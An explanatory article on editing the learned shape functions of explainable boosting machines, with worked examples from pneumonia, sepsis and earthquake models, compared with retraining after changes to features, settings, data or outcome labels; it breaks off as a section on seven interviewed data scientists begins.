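# Editing a model's learned shape functions by hand, compared with feature engineering and retraining

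## How additive models work and why their curves sometimes need correcting

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a prediction model whose score is a constant plus a sum of separate functions, one for each feature (an input, such as a patient's age). Each function depends only on its own feature, so a person can plot it as a curve and read off how much any value adds to the score. Someone who knows the subject may think a curve is wrong. A doctor may see the predicted risk of death fall at an age where it ought to rise, or a lender may find a score that nobody could explain to the applicant. This happens often. All seven data scientists in a study by Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), *Interpretability, Then What?*, had met counterintuitive patterns in models they built at work, but they disagreed about what to do about them.

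### From curves to a probability

Written out for p features, the model is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is the constant, and x₁ to xₚ are the feature values. Each f is a shape function, a learned curve that gives one feature's contribution. The link function g puts the outcome on a scale where adding contributions makes sense. If the outcome is a quantity such as a price, g can leave it unchanged. If the outcome is yes or no, E[y] is a probability, and plain addition could push it above 1 or below 0. In that case g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p now stands for the probability. Log-odds can take any value, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns a total score back into a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of −2 means about 12%. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting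 score.

In an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of GAM that comes with the open-source package InterpretML, every shape function is a step function. The software divides a feature's range into bins, and all values in a bin share one score. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* describes a toy model with two features, a country and a number, and a constant of 450. The number is cut at 7.5 and 8.5, which makes three bins, with scores of 42.3, 15.4 and −57.7. Fiji has a score of 84.6 and Peru −42.3. The prediction for Fiji and 8.0 is the constant plus the two matching scores, or 450 + 84.6 + 15.4 = 550. The model stores its scores in a table, and the heights on the plotted curve are the same numbers. Changing a number in the table therefore changes the model, and the plot still describes it exactly.

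Predicting a yes-or-no outcome takes one more step. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) modelled deaths from pneumonia, with a baseline death rate near 10%, or log-odds of −2.197. The example patient here is 86, with a history of asthma and a fever above 41.5 °C. The age and fever scores below come from that paper's model, with the fever score rounded to a full point. The asthma score comes from *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), which found that a history of asthma cut the odds of death by 20% (ln 0.8 is about −0.22). The combined scores are an illustration, not the output of any one model.

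| Term | Patient's value | Score (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −2.197 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| History of asthma | yes | −0.22 |
| Total | | −1.067 |

The total converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.067), or 25.6%. If someone sets the asthma score to zero, the total becomes −0.847 and the probability rises to 30.0%. For a patient who is average in every other way, the same change raises the prediction only from 8.2% to 10.0%. Changing a score on a curve shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every patient it applies to, but the shift in probability varies, and in this example it is larger for the patient already at high risk.

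Caruana and colleagues shifted each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. A positive score then means more risk than the baseline, and someone can delete a whole curve without biasing the predictions overall.

An EBM learns its curves in very small steps. All the curves start flat at zero. The algorithm fits a tiny decision tree to the current prediction errors using one feature alone, and adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and keeps cycling through them all. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, developed this way of combining boosting with small trees and found that it beat the smooth curves (splines) of earlier GAMs on most of their datasets. A tree with two leaves gives one score below a cut point and another above it, so adding thousands of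 them produces a curve shaped like a staircase. Taking turns in small steps means that the order of the features hardly matters, and it spreads credit among correlated features. Once the single-feature curves are in place, the algorithm searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter jointly, and fits an interaction term, drawn as a heat map, for each of the strongest pairs. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the current defaults are two-leaf trees, up to 1,024 bins per feature, and 16 repetitions on different subsets of the data, whose spread is used for error bars. Since February 2024 the default training also smooths the curves early on and departs from strict turn-taking, so two versions of the software can draw different curves from the same data.

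An additive model learns one curve for every feature. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, trained an EBM on 369 features of patients with a nerve disease and got 379 terms, which is a lot of plots to check carefully.

### The asthma curve

The standard example of a curve that needs correcting comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and low-risk ones treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with a ROC-AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model with one weight per feature. (ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) But the project also tested a program that learned readable rules, one of which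 was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The researchers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, as one of them recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they decided that the pattern was probably real, because most pneumonia patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, or even into intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. A hospital that used the prediction to decide on admissions would have sent such patients home without the care that lowered their risk.

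The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and the team knew how to remove it, for example by dropping the asthma feature or retraining without the asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks had learned other such patterns that no one had noticed. If pregnant women also got quick and aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had the asthma problem too, but as a single visible weight that a person could change.

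Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a GAM with interaction terms using the method that EBMs now implement. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The model learned the asthma curve again, along with two similar curves that the original project had missed, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Lengerich and colleagues put the reduction in the odds of death at 18% for lung disease and more than 30% for chest pain.

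The doctors said that quicker treatment "probably" explained the lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, and there is some reason to keep the "probably". *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality among COVID-19 patients in Spain* pooled several studies and found 22% lower odds of death for patients with asthma, and 27% lower among patients already in hospital. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients with severe sepsis*, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. These patients were all critically ill already, so faster admission to intensive care cannot easily explain the whole gap, although coming to hospital earlier or other differences between the groups might. COVID-19 and sepsis are different diseases from pneumonia, and none of this evidence is experimental,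 but quicker treatment may not fully explain the lower risk in pneumonia either.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of mistake this was. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that nothing was wrong with the curve. The data could be used to estimate how likely a patient is to survive with the usual hospital care, but the project's goal was to predict how likely the patient is to survive if sent home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, and for asthma the assumption failed. On this view, changing the asthma score patches a model that people are putting to the wrong use. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, gives a fairly similar diagnosis but a different remedy. He considers the model good for health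 insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care, but thinks it needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions.

### Four reasons a curve can look wrong

The asthma curve accurately reflects a pattern in the data, but using it to guide care would do harm. Other curves may look odd because there are too few cases, the data are faulty, or the expert is mistaken. All of these can look much the same on the screen, as an unexpected dip or bump.

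In the pneumonia model, the risk score climbs steeply from the late sixties, levels off around 90, and then falls above 100 to about the level of someone 30 years younger. The most likely explanation for the fall is noise from too few cases. Caruana and colleagues suspected mild overfitting, meaning that the curve had followed chance patterns in the training data. There were very few patients over 95, and the error bars were wide enough to fit a flat line. When Wang and colleagues set out to fix the same stretch of curve, only 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample fell inside it. Both groups also mention the possibility that people who live to 100 are unusually hardy, but settling that would take more data than 28 patients provide.

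The heart-rate curve in the same data looks wrong because of how staff recorded heart rates. The model adds 0.22 to the score for any heart rate between 38 and 125, a range that includes nearly every healthy adult. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) found, in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, that the dataset has no patients in that range. For 91% of patients the heart rate is missing and entered as zero, apparently because staff did not record rates they considered normal. The patients with healthy heart rates are therefore all at zero, where the curve gives −0.04, and the algorithm filled in the curve between 38 and 125 from the dangerously slow and dangerously fast rates on either side. This does no harm as long as future records follow the same practice. But if a hospital enters a real heart rate of 72 for an otherwise average patient, the model predicts a risk of 12.2%,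 when it should be about 9.6%.

A true pattern that would do harm in the intended use is harder to catch, because more data of the same kind will also contain it. So will held-out data, the cases kept back for testing, since those patients went to the same hospitals and had the same care. Lengerich and colleagues give an example with stronger evidence than the asthma one. In three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital, patients with a blood sodium level above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. The most recent records also list treatments, and they show that doctors gave more fluids and electrolytes once sodium passed 150. A model that ranked patients by this curve could direct treatment away from the people who benefit most from it.

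Sometimes the expert is wrong about a curve that is correct. Wang and colleagues describe a model of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that a physician on their team had trained on data from 26,564 children. One feature was breathing rate, measured as the difference from the normal rate for the child's age. The curve was U-shaped, as expected, but its lowest point was at about −5 instead of 0, as if the safest children were those who breathed too slowly. The team could easily have shifted the curve, but they left its centre where it was because they decided that the stated norm was the problem. They reasoned that the textbook range for adults is 12 to 20 breaths a minute, while healthy adults actually take 12 to 15. This explanation is only plausible, because it applies an argument about adults to a model of children.

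A single curve can have more than one of these causes. If people with asthma really do somewhat better than doctors expect, even with equal care, then the asthma curve is partly a harmful true pattern and partly a correction to doctors' expectations. Separating the causes takes people who know both the illness and how the records were produced. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) gave this task to two senior physicians and the model's developer, who agreed on grounds for rejecting a curve before reviewing the curves one by one.

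Someone who wants to change a curve has three options. A direct edit changes the finished curve's scores by hand, with no new training, for instance in Wang and colleagues' interactive tool, GAM Changer. Retraining fits the model again after a change to its features, settings or data. Constrained refitting also fits the model again, but requires the curve's shape to meet a stated condition, such as never decreasing.

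## The case for editing the curves directly

Because the model's score is a sum, editing one shape function leaves the constant and all the other functions unchanged, and patients outside the edited bins keep their old scores. An expert can see the whole change on the plot, and it takes effect at once, without retraining.

Every effect of an edit on a GAM's scores is visible. Wang and colleagues, including Caruana and InterpretML developer Harsha Nori, think this gives additive models a real advantage. Researchers had also edited neural networks, for instance by adjusting particular neurons to change what appears in a generated image. But they relied on after-the-fact explanations of the network, could change only a few of its behaviours, and probably caused effects they did not know about.

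In his 2017 keynote, Caruana argued that a hospital could not safely use a model trained on a million patients, even one with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on test data, unless a human expert was first able to understand and edit it. He thinks the problems come mostly from the data and the outcome chosen for training, not from the learning algorithm. If so, switching to another algorithm will not help. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), a paper on an early version of the editing tool, gives an example from the pneumonia data. XGBoost and random forests, two popular kinds of model that nobody can read as curves, also predict that risk drops after the age of 100, but the drop is much harder to find in them.

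Caruana also advises modellers to keep suspect features in during training and remove their effect afterwards. A modeller who drops the asthma feature beforehand has no asthma curve to inspect, so they cannot tell whether there was a problem and will find it harder to correct. He gives the same advice for race, gender and social class.

The InterpretML documentation gives a more technical reason to wait until training is over. An EBM can be trained under a constraint such as "never decreasing", but the developers generally recommend applying the constraint to the finished curve. During training, the algorithm may compensate for the restricted curve by using a correlated feature, which can hide the pattern that the expert objected to. It can't do this once training has stopped.

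Editing a curve leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but if the model has interaction terms, the edit may not remove the whole effect. An effect of age can be split in many ways between the age curve and the heat maps that combine age with another feature, just as, in Caruana's example, 10x equals 5x + 5x or 100x − 90x. Someone could therefore remove a dip from the age curve by moving it into a heat map, which Caruana calls cheating because every prediction would stay the same. A direct edit does change the predictions, because the heat maps stay fixed, but any part of the dip that was already in a heat map remains. If a feature must never lower the score, InterpretML advises leaving out every interaction term that includes it.

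### The operations in GAM Changer

Caruana ended his keynote by asking for help building tools for experts. At the time, anyone editing a model had to write code to adjust particular scores, which ruled out most doctors. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, which runs in a web browser, to remove that obstacle. To adjust scores, the user loads a trained model and a sample of cases, chooses a feature, draws a box around some of its bins and clicks a button.

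The table applies the main operations to four neighbouring bins of equal width. The scores and patient numbers are made up for illustration.

| Operation | Bin 1 (100 patients) | Bin 2 (20) | Bin 3 (60) | Bin 4 (40) | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| Move up by 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.500 |
| Interpolate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.418 |
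| Make monotone (increasing) | 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| Align to the left bin | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Align to the right bin | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Align to the average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

The user moves bins by dragging them up or down. Interpolating replaces the selected scores with a straight line from the first to the last, and variants use a chosen number of equal steps or a fitted regression line. Aligning gives all the selected bins the same score. Deleting sets their scores to zero, the average score for that feature.

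The monotone operation can make a stretch of curve either never fall or never rise. It works only on the selected range, so an editor can ask for a fall on the left side of a U-shaped curve and a rise on the right. It uses isotonic regression, a standard method that finds the closest sequence of scores obeying the rule. Let s be a bin's old score, m its new score and n its number of patients. For k bins, the method chooses the new scores that minimise

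n₁(m₁ − s₁)² + n₂(m₂ − s₂)² + … + nₖ(mₖ − sₖ)²

subject to m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ mₖ.

This is easy to do by hand for the four bins. Going from left to right, the step from 0.30 to 0.50 is fine, but the step from 0.50 to 0.40 is a drop. The remedy is to merge those two bins and give both of them their average, weighted by the number of patients:

(20 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.40) / 80 = 34 / 80 = 0.425

The merged score is above the 0.30 on its left and below the 0.60 on its right, so no more bins need merging. If it had fallen below 0.30, the left bin would have had to be merged too. The weighted average is closer to 0.40 than the plain average of 0.45 because three times as many patients had a score of 0.40.

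Interpolation also removes the drop, but it changes the scores more. It shifts the score by 0.10 for all 80 patients in the two middle bins, while the monotone edit shifts it by 0.075 for 20 of them and by 0.025 for the other 60. The sum above is 0.80 for interpolation and 0.15 for the monotone edit. Interpolation also doesn't depend on how many patients are in each bin, and here it raises the average score slightly, while isotonic regression always leaves the average of the selected bins unchanged.

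Interpolating also takes more knowledge to justify than making the curve monotone. An expert who interpolates assumes that risk rises at a steady rate as the feature rises, while monotonicity requires only that risk does not fall. One of the edits to the sepsis model depended on this difference.

### Edits to the sepsis model

A physician on the team had trained the sepsis model on children's hospital records to predict whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis. Its inputs are seven measurements, such as temperature and heart rate, and 83 yes-or-no features for keywords like "fever" or "fall" in the description of why the child came in. Its ROC-AUC on held-out data was 0.865. Wang and colleagues report that the physician loaded 5,000 of the training cases, shared the screen with three researchers on a video call, and discussed each edit with them before making it.

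Temperature came up first, as the most important feature. Its curve was U-shaped, which made sense because both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. The physician changed three details:

- **A peak at 96 °F (35.6 °C).** There is no physiological reason for a child at 96 °F to be at higher risk than one at 95 °F, so the physician interpolated the scores from 95 to 96.5 °F.
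- **A dip between 103 and 104 °F.** The curve is roughly flat from 100 to 104 °F, which is plausible because many of these children get medicine to bring the fever down. The dip was suspicious. Doctors may wait to see whether the medicine works, and sepsis treatment then starts too late for the model to count it. A lower score could persuade other doctors that these children are healthier than they are, so the physician levelled the stretch with the align tool.
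- **Several small dips between 104 and 105.5 °F.** These did not fit anything the physician knew about fever, and the monotone tool removed them.

The physician was thinking of a child who dies because a reading happens to fall into one of those dips and the model raises no alarm. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

For breathing rate, the model predicted that risk fell once a child's rate was more than 21 breaths a minute below the norm for their age. The team had no physiological explanation for this, so they flattened the curve there. On the high side of the U-shaped curve, the risk fluctuated where it should only have risen, so they made the curve monotone between 7 and 40 breaths above the norm. They decided against interpolating because a straight line would have erased a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above the norm,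 which the monotone edit kept. The plateau is a useful signal because rates in that range are common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who seldom need treatment for sepsis.

Systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) was harder to edit. The predicted risk rose as pressure fell below the norm, peaked at 15 points below, and then dropped. Only 118 of the 5,000 children were between 10 and 20 points below the norm, and 19 were lower still. Readings further from normal are more likely to indicate sepsis, but they are also more likely to be faulty. The physician gave every bin below −15 a score of 0.38, to match the bin just to their right. Readings below −20 were most likely errors, so the edit could cause false alarms, which the physician accepted. The team also interpolated across a fluctuation they could not explain, between 60 and 80 points above the norm.

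At the top of the blood-pressure curve, the risk jumps for readings more than 95 points above the norm. These readings were probably errors too, but the team left the jump alone. At the low end, they had raised the curve because it gave doubtful readings a low risk. They made both choices because the physician would rather have a false alarm than miss a case of sepsis.

This preference determined the edits where the data were weakest, but not every edit followed it, since removing the peak at 96 °F lowered the predicted risk for some children. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would edit differently for another disease. In prostate cancer screening, for example, they consider false positives much riskier, so they might prioritize lowering the predicted risk.

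A hospital can also act on such a preference without editing anything, by lowering the score at which the alarm goes off, but that affects every patient, including the great majority whose readings are reliable. Editing the curve limits the extra caution to the doubtful readings, which seems reasonable. The scores in those bins then combine an estimate of how likely the child is to receive treatment with a judgment about which mistake is worse, and someone who sees only the finished curve cannot separate the two.

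### Edits to the pneumonia model

One of the machine learning researchers edited the pneumonia model while a physician and two other colleagues discussed the edits on a call. The model was built with data from the same patients as before, and its ROC-AUC on held-out data was 0.853.

The age curve rises abruptly at 87, where Wang and colleagues calculate that the predicted likelihood of dying is 4.89% higher than at 86. A patient's health doesn't change that much just from turning 87. They worried that patients just below the jump might miss care because the model underestimates their risk, so they interpolated the curve from 81 to 87, which raises the scores in between and makes the increase gradual.

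Above 100, they aligned the curve with the bin to its left, which covers ages 98 to 100. They did not claim to know that the drop was false, but the physicians feared that it would deprive old people of care and thought that only strong evidence would justify that risk. This edit, like the blood-pressure edits, follows the principle that a reassuring pattern needs evidence to stay in the model.

For asthma, Wang and colleagues used the delete tool, which raised the score from about −0.2 to 0. They say this gives asthmatic patients an average risk, and they call the edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the score. The edit is a little more conservative than it sounds, because the model still predicts a very slightly lower risk with asthma than without it. The two scores on the asthma curve have to average zero over all patients, so if asthmatic patients started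 at −0.2, the others must have started slightly above zero, and deleting only the asthma score leaves that small positive score in place.

The team wanted further experiments to show whether the score should be higher. The decisive experiment would mean sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia home to find out how many die, and it is hard to see how anyone could run it. Caruana had said in his keynote that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical. If he is right, someone will have to set the final score largely by clinical judgment, whatever method they use to put it into the model.

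### What the editor sees while editing

GAM Changer makes it easy to change a model that may affect people's lives. Its designers knew this was dangerous, so they put three panels next to the curve to guard against careless edits.

The metric panel recalculates the model's performance after every change. For a yes-or-no outcome, it gives the accuracy, the balanced accuracy (which counts both outcomes equally), the ROC-AUC and a table of right and wrong predictions. The user can calculate these for all the loaded cases, for the selected bins only, or for one group such as women. The narrower views are needed because a small edit hardly shows in the overall figures. Raising the risk above age 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients out of 5,000. The team could see, by looking only at the 28 patients in the edited range, that these two were survivors whom the model now classified as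 deaths.

The 5,000 cases came from the training data. The original curve was fitted to them, so the comparison was somewhat biased against any edit. The tool also accepts a separate validation set, which gives a fairer test.

The feature panel shows who else an edit will affect by comparing the selected cases with all the training data on every other feature. It ranks the features by how much they differ, measured as the Euclidean distance between the two lists of proportions. For example, if half of all patients are women but 75% of the selected ones are, the distance is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. When the team selected the patients over 100, gender ranked second among the categorical features, because women live longer and made up a disproportionate share of the group. Editing the age curve for these patients would therefore disproportionately affect women. With only 28 patients,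 though, proportions can differ a good deal by chance, so a high rank is a reason to look more closely and may not reflect a real difference.

The history panel is modeled on Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. It records each edit with a time, an identifier and a note. The tool drafts the note, and the user can rewrite it to explain the reason for the edit. The user can return to any earlier version or discard an edit, and must confirm every edit before saving. The saved file contains the new scores and the full history, which auditors can also use. When the user loads the file into Python, GAM Changer applies the edits to a copy of the model and leaves the original unchanged.

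Wang and colleagues warn that users could still overfit the model, add harmful bias or deliberately manipulate predictions. They call for guidelines and for research on how to audit edits.

### Editing an earthquake model

In a recent engineering example, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) went further than the medical researchers by editing interaction terms as well as curves. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, they trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model predicts lateral spreading, in which wet soil loses its strength during the shaking and the ground slides sideways. It uses five features, including groundwater depth and the strength of the shaking, and has a heat map for each of the ten pairs of features.

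Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, since more of the soil is saturated. But the model gave a negative score to sites with groundwater less than 0.7 metres down. The heat map for groundwater and shaking had a similar fault. It subtracted 0.7 from the score where groundwater was shallow and the shaking was strongest, which should be the most dangerous combination.

To correct a curve, the engineers fitted a monotone curve to the part that made physical sense and used it to replace the part that did not. A heat map is harder to redraw by hand, so they built a substitute from the corrected curves and used it only where the learned map differed greatly from physical expectations. They did not retrain the model, and they considered the 4–5% loss in accuracy acceptable.

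Whether the edit is acceptable depends on why the model was wrong. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and just two of them had spread, compared with about 42% of sites in the whole dataset. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something missing from the model, such as soil type, kept those places stable. If so, the original curve was right about these sites for a reason it could not represent, and the edited curve will overestimate their risk. The edit makes sense for using the model in places with different soil, but less sense for predicting what would happen at the same 21 sites in another earthquake.

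### What the software offers in 2026

InterpretML, the package behind most of these models, now has several editing functions of its own. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, the developers added the first of them, `monotonize`, in May 2023 and the others in August of that year. The release notes for version 0.7.7, which NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) reproduces from March, list no changes to them. InterpretML documents them as follows:

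| Function | What it does to a trained model |
|---|---|
| `monotonize` | Makes a whole curve rise or fall throughout, using isotonic regression |
| `scale` | Multiplies a curve or heat map by a constant; zero switches it off |
| `remove_terms` | Deletes chosen curves or heat maps |
| `remove_features` | Deletes a feature with every curve and heat map that uses it |
| `copy` | Makes a duplicate, so that the original stays intact |
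| `sweep` | Clears out parts that no longer affect predictions |

These functions act on whole curves or heat maps. None of them moves, aligns or interpolates a chosen range of bins, which is what most of the medical edits needed. A programmer can still make such an edit by writing new numbers into the table of scores. InterpretML's official example, *Custom Interactions*, overwrites other parts of a trained model this way, including the constant, and clears the stored error bars.

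The developers still present editing as a normal step. Under the heading "EBMs are glassbox models, so we can edit them", InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* takes a model trained to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and makes its age curve increasing with a single line of code. This is a strange curve to choose, because many people earn less once they retire, so a fall at older ages may well be real. The example gives no reason for removing the fall, which shows how easily someone can make an unjustified edit.

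GAM Changer seems to be out of date. In late 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / interpretml/gam-changer issues and pull requests* still listed open reports that the tool did not work properly with newer versions of InterpretML. One user could not load a model after applying `monotonize`, InterpretML's own editing function, to a feature.

Wang and colleagues regarded accuracy on the training and test data as secondary to how an edited model performs in its intended use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there over time. More than four years later, there seems to be no published result from that hospital.

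## The case for changing the inputs and retraining

A direct edit corrects one model but doesn't change the records, features and settings that produced the wrong curve, so the next model trained from them will probably have the same fault. The usual remedy is to change one or more of these and retrain, and some faults can't be corrected properly any other way.

One such fault comes from intensive-care data. The P/F ratio measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood, so a low value is a bad sign. Chen and colleagues trained an EBM to predict death and found that risk fell as the ratio rose, except for a deep dip at about 323. Doctors had not measured the ratio in 60% of the patients, apparently because a quick check had shown that their oxygen was fine. Whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average of the measured values, 323.6. The bin at 323 therefore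 contains many fairly healthy patients and a few with impaired lungs. An editor has to give them all the same score, which will be wrong for one group or the other. If the modeller records a missing ratio as −1 and retrains, the two groups get separate scores.

Repairing the records also helps every later model trained on them. Staff had left normal heart rates blank, and Chen and colleagues think the best remedy for the heart-rate curve would be to record the true rates. Neural networks and random forests trained on the same records would probably make the same mistake as the EBM. The researchers edited the curve only because it is often impossible to go back and collect missing data. They add that filling in the blanks with rates spread evenly between 38 and 125, then retraining, would have given a similar curve.

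Retraining also refits all the curves together. In an edited model, the other curves were fitted alongside the old curve, and nothing adjusts them to the new one. Anyone with the data, the script and the same version of the software can also reproduce the retrained model. InterpretML fixes the random seed by default.

### Changing the features

The pneumonia model's drop in risk above age 100 is a good test case because it is based on so few patients. Wang and colleagues found 28 patients over 100 in a sample of 5,000 training cases, so the full training set of about 9,900 probably has around 56.

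Removing the age feature eliminates the drop, but also everything else the model had learned about age, its most important feature. Correlated features would then take over part of the effect.

Capping is gentler. The modeller records everyone over 95 as 95 and retrains, so that all these patients share one score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 200 training patients are aged 95 to 100 and would have a score of 0.45, while the 56 older ones would have 0.05. The shared score will be close to the weighted average:

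(200 × 0.45 + 56 × 0.05) / 256 ≈ 0.36

Capping age and retraining removes the drop, but it also lowers a 97-year-old's score from 0.45 to 0.36. Aligning the same stretch by hand changed only the oldest patients' scores. The retrained model still learns from the 56 patients, which somewhat lowers the predicted risk for people a few years younger. Someone who trusts the data will see that as a point in favour of retraining, but the physicians on Wang's team might not.

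The program that prepares future patients' data must also apply the cap, or the model will receive ages higher than any in its training data. With an EBM, the modeller can avoid this step by choosing the bins for age, since InterpretML accepts a list of cut points for a single feature. Placing the last cut at 95 has much the same effect as a cap, and the model then bins future patients' ages itself.

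### Changing the training settings

Most settings apply to the whole model. The defaults below are for yes-or-no outcomes and come from InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*. The effects are expectations based on how the algorithm works, not results from tests on the pneumonia data.

| Setting | Default | Effect on the drop above 100 | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of bins | 1,024 | Disappears at 20 bins, since the oldest 500 or so patients would share a score | Every other numerical curve has at most 20 steps too |
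| Smoothing rounds | 75 | More rounds may shrink it, but later training can bring it back | Real jumps in other curves may shrink as well |
| Minimum cases per leaf | 4 | Stays at any value up to about 45 | Rare extreme values on other curves lose their own scores |
| Interaction terms | 3 per feature | Stays, because the algorithm fits the single-feature curves first | With fewer terms, some heat maps disappear, usually at some cost in accuracy |
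| Share of cases set aside to decide when training stops | 15% | A larger share may shrink it | Other curves may flatten |

Raising the minimum number of cases per leaf would do little to prevent the drop at age 100, even though the drop rests on few patients. A two-leaf tree cuts the age range once, and a cut at 100 puts everyone older in one leaf. An EBM averages several submodels, each trained on about 85% of the cases, so that leaf would hold about 48 patients. The suggested range for the minimum in InterpretML is 2 to 20, which would allow this cut. Even with a minimum of 60, the algorithm could cut a year or two below 100 and produce a slightly shallower drop. A narrow dip in the middle of a curve is even harder to prevent this way, because the algorithm can build it from two separate cuts, each with plenty of patients on both sides.

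In the smoothing rounds, the algorithm picks cut points at random instead of searching for the best ones. This gives each curve a rough shape before the ordinary rounds add sharp detail. InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* reports that a model trained on 50,000 artificial cases, with 5,000 smoothing rounds and an added penalty, recovered the functions used to generate the data. The developers could check this because they had written the functions themselves. Nobody knows the true age curve for pneumonia, so a modeller who smooths away the drop can't tell from the curve whether it was noise.

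### Changing the data or the outcome

Someone could start by checking the 56 patients' records, since a few may have a mistyped date of birth and so few records take little time to check. If the ages are right, the modeller can give these patients less weight in training, so that errors on them count less when the algorithm fits the model. But the weight applies to all of a patient's data, so lowering it to fix the age curve also reduces what these patients contribute to the curves for temperature, blood pressure and everything else.

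Of these remedies, only collecting more cases could show whether people over 100 really are at lower risk. If n patients have a death rate of p, the standard error of their log-odds is roughly 1/√(np(1−p)). For 56 patients and a death rate of 15%, assumed here for illustration, that is 0.37, about as large as the entire age score of an 86-year-old in the earlier example. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 780 patients over the age of 100. At the same proportion of centenarians, the hospitals would need records of about 140,000 pneumonia patients.

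Recent work has concentrated on finding and repairing faulty records automatically. *CURED* (2026) presents a demonstrator in which users add realistic errors to a table and then try methods for detecting and cleaning them. *TabClean* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write a reusable cleaning program. It needs one to two hours of human labelling per dataset, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for Baran, an older system, but the program can also clean later tables. In *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), correcting wrong outcome labels and retraining raised accuracy to 75.5%, a relative gain of about 6%. That test used news articles, so the gain may not carry over to tables of patients or borrowers. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025) uses EBMs to study how data quality affects software defect prediction. The EBMs predict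 a classifier's accuracy from five measures of data quality, and their curves show how accuracy changes as each flaw gets worse.

Data-cleaning tools should help most when a curve is wrong because the records are wrong. But a recorded age of 103 is probably correct, and so is a recorded history of asthma. A perfect cleaning program would leave both unchanged, and the retrained model would learn the same curves again.

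For the asthma problem, changing the outcome is more promising. If the hospital counts admission to intensive care as a bad outcome alongside death, a patient with asthma who was saved by intensive care no longer looks like a low-risk case. The new outcome is closer to what the hospital wants to know, but it changes the meaning of every curve in the model, and it works only if the hospital recorded who went to intensive care and why.

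A meteorological project shows how hard it can be to define the outcome a model is trained to predict. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, wanted an EBM to find overshooting tops, domes of cloud that rise above the flat top of a thunderstorm and often accompany severe weather. Labelling them by hand is laborious, so the team used existing labels for convection, the rising air that produces thunderstorms, and deleted those where the cloud top was warmer than 250 K (−23 °C). This removed 30,241 of the 377,878 labelled pixels in the training set. The remaining labels still covered far more than the overshooting tops, and the researchers call the attempt unsuccessful. They had also designed features to detect the bumpy texture of these clouds, and after training they edited two of the curves by hand.

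### How seven data scientists corrected their models

Wang and colleagues interviewed practitioners about this as part of their test of GAM Changer. They recruited seven data scientists through InterpretML's online issue board. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. All had built GAMs for their jobs, and six did so at least a few times a month. Each took part in a one-hour video session that included an 8-minute tutorial.

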